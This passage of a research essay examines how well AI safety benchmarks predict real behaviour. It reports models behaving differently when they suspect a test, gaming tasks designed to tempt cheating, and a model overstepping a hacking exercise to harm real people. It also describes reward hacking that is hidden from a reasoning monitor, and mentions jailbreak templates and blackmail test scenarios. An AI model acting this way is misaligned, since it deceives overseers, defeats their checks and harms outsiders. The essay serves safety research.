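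The team also examined three kinds of behaviour that the four benchmarks do not score: success at simulated customer-service tasks from τ²-bench, which tests ordinary agent skill; avoidance of blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios designed to elicit either; and safety on 50 forbidden prompts placed inside three published jailbreak templates. The adjusted figures below are partial rank correlations that control for capability, much as the earlier adjustment controlled for reply length.

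| | Task success | Avoiding blackmail and leaks | Resisting jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, unadjusted | 0.60 | −0.44 | 0.08 |
| R-Judge specificity, adjusted | −0.09 | 0.37 | −0.11 |
| InjecAgent, adjusted | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| AgentHarm, adjusted | −0.23 | 0.13 | 0.72 |

Among the adjusted figures, only the 0.72 correlation between AgentHarm and jailbreak resistance is clearly different from zero. It is based on 19 models from eight developers. Resampling whole developers gives an interval from 0.17 to 0.97, so the correlation could be anywhere from modest to nearly perfect.

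Wang's team calls this convergent evidence, because both tests score compliance with harmful requests. The evidence is fairly good, since the tasks and prompts differ. Both tests used OpenAI models as judges, but when the team replaced the AgentHarm score with a refusal rate judged by Gemini, the correlation was still 0.67. Botched attempts are also less likely to explain the result, because a refusal rate gives no credit for them. AgentHarm does not seem to reward models that refuse everything, since its scores had almost no correlation with over-refusal on XSTest (−0.01 across 17 models).

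Missing results are a bigger worry because two models produced no usable AgentHarm score. If both had scored 0.90, the correlation would be 0.46, with an interval from −0.22 to 0.90.

The small correlations with task success are weak evidence that safety scores are distinct from agent skill, because a panel of 18 models has an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation only if its true size is about 0.62 or more. AgentHarm's correlation is −0.23, which is not statistically significant, and the interval around it runs from −0.79 to 0.23. If incompetent agents look safe on AgentHarm, skilled agents should score worse, and the interval includes the strong negative correlation this would produce. Wang's team therefore says that the result does not establish discriminant validity.

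To show that a correlation is negligible, a researcher would have to state beforehand the largest correlation that would still count as negligible, then show that the whole confidence interval lies within that limit. With a limit of 0.3 in either direction and an observed correlation of exactly zero, this takes about 45 independent models. The scores would also need to be reliable, because noise alone can make an imprecise metric look distinct from everything.

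Correlations with capability can also change when more models are tested. When the team extended two of the outside tests to about 40 models, capability's correlation with avoiding blackmail or leaks went from −0.44 to −0.16, and its correlation with jailbreak resistance went from 0.08 to 0.34. Both changes could be due to chance.

### When adjusting for capability is a mistake

Adjusting a safety score for capability makes sense if capability distorts the score, but not if capability makes models safer and the researcher wants to know how safe they are. For example, a model has to understand a disguised request before it can recognise the harm in it. When capability helps in this way, some of the difference in safety between a strong model and a weak one is real, and the adjustment removes it.

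Suppose a metric loads 0.9 on safety, and safety correlates 0.7 with how rarely a model causes harm in use. The metric then correlates 0.63 with rarity of harm. Suppose also that capability correlates 0.9 with safety and affects the metric and the harm only by making models safer. Adjusting for capability lowers the 0.63 to 0.26, although the metric measures safety as well as before. A researcher who saw only the adjusted figure might discard a metric that predicts harm well.

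Adjusting safety scores for capability can also hide harm that capability causes. If a stronger model gives more usable instructions after a jailbreak, its replies are more harmful, but comparing it with weaker models "at equal capability" would leave out that extra harm.

Whether to adjust a safety score for general capability depends on the claim. Someone who claims that a new training method made models safer should show an improvement beyond what capability alone would bring. A company choosing between two finished models has no reason to adjust, because its users will be affected by the model's behaviour whether or not it comes from general capability. Ren and colleagues propose defining safety research by goals that are empirically separable from general advances in capability. That seems a sensible rule for deciding which research deserves credit, but it would be a poor definition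 of a safe model.

As with reply length, the correlations alone do not show which calculation is right, so it helps to compare models of similar capability. Among the stronger models in Wang's extended panel, scores for avoiding blackmail and leaks ran from 0.01 to 1.00, and scores for resisting jailbreaks from 0.45 to 0.99. Differences in MMLU and GPQA scores leave most of that spread unexplained. But those exams do not test tool use or planning, so models with equal exam scores may still differ in the skills an agent needs.

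### Being tested as a shared method

If models behave differently when they recognise a test, then being tested is a method that all benchmarks share, and a matrix built only from tests cannot isolate its effect. Suppose that some of the apparent noise in the invented construct-heavy metrics is really a tendency to behave well under test, and that every score loads 0.3 on this tendency. Each of the 36 correlations then rises by 0.09. Correlations between scores that share neither construct nor method rise from 0.26 to 0.35, and those between scores for the same construct from different methods rise from 0.64 to 0.73. The metrics therefore pass Campbell and Fiske's comparisons by the same margins as before. A researcher who fitted a factor model would see only a higher correlation between the constructs, 0.47 instead of 0.40.

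*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being evaluated significantly more than earlier models did, and that its internal activity could largely distinguish tests from real use. The company had so far seen only modest effects on behaviour.

Estimates of how common evaluation awareness is depend heavily on the definition. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model privately considered that it might be under test in about 29 percent of test transcripts. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic counted only transcripts in which the awareness seemed to shape a concrete choice and still arrived at 43 percent, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5 and 32 percent for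 Opus 5. Cheema objects that the company gives little indication of whether the awareness made behaviour better or worse, or by how much. The objection is fair, because a researcher who wants to correct a safety score needs the size and direction of the effect, which can't be determined from a count of affected transcripts.

What a model writes is an even weaker guide. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, found that a preview version of Opus 4.5 did not often say it was convinced it was in a safety evaluation. But a model can suspect a test without mentioning it, and some developers show little of their models' reasoning.

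*SayDo* (2026), a benchmark for models that control robots, compares how models behave when their reasoning expresses suspicion of being evaluated and when it does not. Where the reasoning was visible, it expressed suspicion in 19 percent of single-reply episodes and 6 percent of episodes in which the model steered a robot step by step. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which accounted for most of the episodes with suspicion, acted unsafely in 24 percent of its episodes with suspicion and 39 percent of its others. Two other open models also acted unsafely less often when their reasoning expressed suspicion.

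A 15-point difference would be serious if suspicion caused it. The danger of the task could also explain the difference, since an obviously hazardous task may both look like a test and be easy to decline. Suspicion did not always lead to caution. In one episode, a model noted that refusing might be the correct response to a simulated evaluation, decided that the test probably required pouring the liquid, and poured it.

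Experiments avoid the problem of obvious danger by keeping the task the same. peralice (2026) ran a quick, tentative experiment of this kind in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, adding one line to the prompt of a task designed to tempt models into cheating. The line described the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

| | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
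|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |
| Gap | 23 points | 46 points |

The line doubled the gap between the two models, because one responded strongly to it and the other hardly at all. Evaluation awareness could therefore distort rankings as well as absolute scores. The result comes from a single environment and an unusually blunt hint. Still, Fable 5.2 did cheat on an ordinary coding task with exploitable flaws, so its good record in test environments that tempt it to cheat may not carry over to other work.

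Awareness can also make behaviour worse. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute set Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise that required it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network while it had access to the real internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulation and found that the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026).

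Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people, so a mistaken belief that it was in a simulation does not fully explain its behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting bad behaviour as important evidence of a failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Discounting such cases would have meant discounting this one, in which the people were real.

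Suspicion of being tested seems to go with caution in some tests and recklessness in others, so no fixed correction will turn a test score into a prediction about real use. This uncertainty also affects comparisons over time. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of the evaluation. Better behaviour should carry over to real use if it comes from training, but not if it depends on noticing a test. To tell which explanation is right, researchers would have to vary the realism of the setting while keeping the harmful opportunity the same.

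### An indicator that training separated from its construct

A metric that is valid when researchers check it can become invalid once training optimizes against it. In October 2026, Google reported a case involving *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high training score through a shortcut instead of doing the task. In a small training run separate from any production model, a penalty for shortcuts also affected the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

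| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Hacking-related terms in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Signs of hacking in the solutions | Rose by 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

A monitor that searched the reasoning for such terms would have reported a large improvement while the behaviour got worse. At the start, that monitor might well have passed a validation study, because the reasoning mentioned nearly nine in ten hacks. In a comparable Google run where the grading process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which supports the view that the penalty caused the fall.

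The 61 percent is the drop in hacking terms, not the share of hacks the model stopped admitting to. If the signs in the solutions are a fair guide to the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Openly mentioned hacks would have fallen only from about 89 to 80, and unmentioned ones would have risen from 11 to 46. Most of the drop in hacking terms would then come from the model writing less about each hack.

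A developer who trains a model against a refusal judge runs the same risk as in Cronbach and Meehl's example of the coached pupil, because the model may learn whatever wording the judge accepts. The judge's agreement with people before training is then poor evidence about the model after training. Someone would have to recheck the judge on the trained model's replies, preferably against a measure not used in training.

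### Evidence from incidents and use

The hacking exercise scored whether a model could retrieve the data, but its most important result was how the model treated outsiders, which it did not score. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. These incidents don't show whether any safety score could have predicted them. To test that, researchers would need scores and comparable incident counts for many models.

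Wang's outside criteria do not fill this gap because they are also tests, some of them fictional, and the team says that none of them estimates harm in deployment.

A study that used deployment data would need a great deal of it. Suppose one model causes a harmful incident in one of every 100,000 conversations and another does so in two of every 100,000. A researcher would need about 2.4 million conversations with each model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Finding the incidents would also be hard. If a judge wrongly flags 0.1 percent of harmless conversations, a million conversations will produce about 1,000 false alarms and only 10 or 20 real incidents, so people would have to read the flagged conversations.

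Released models are also a selected group. If developers release only models with good safety scores, the scores of released models will vary less than those of all the models trained. Halving the standard deviation of the scores would reduce a correlation of 0.60 with incident rates to about 0.35. A weak correlation among released models would therefore not prove that the score is useless for deciding what to release.

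Differences in safeguards and users also complicate the comparison. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but Fable 5.1 is available for general use behind extra safeguards, while only vetted users get direct access to Mythos 5.1. Their incident rates could differ widely even though the underlying model is equally inclined to refuse in both. A developer could avoid much of this problem by randomly assigning similar users to two versions of a model with the same safeguards, then checking whether the version with the better safety score causes fewer incidents.
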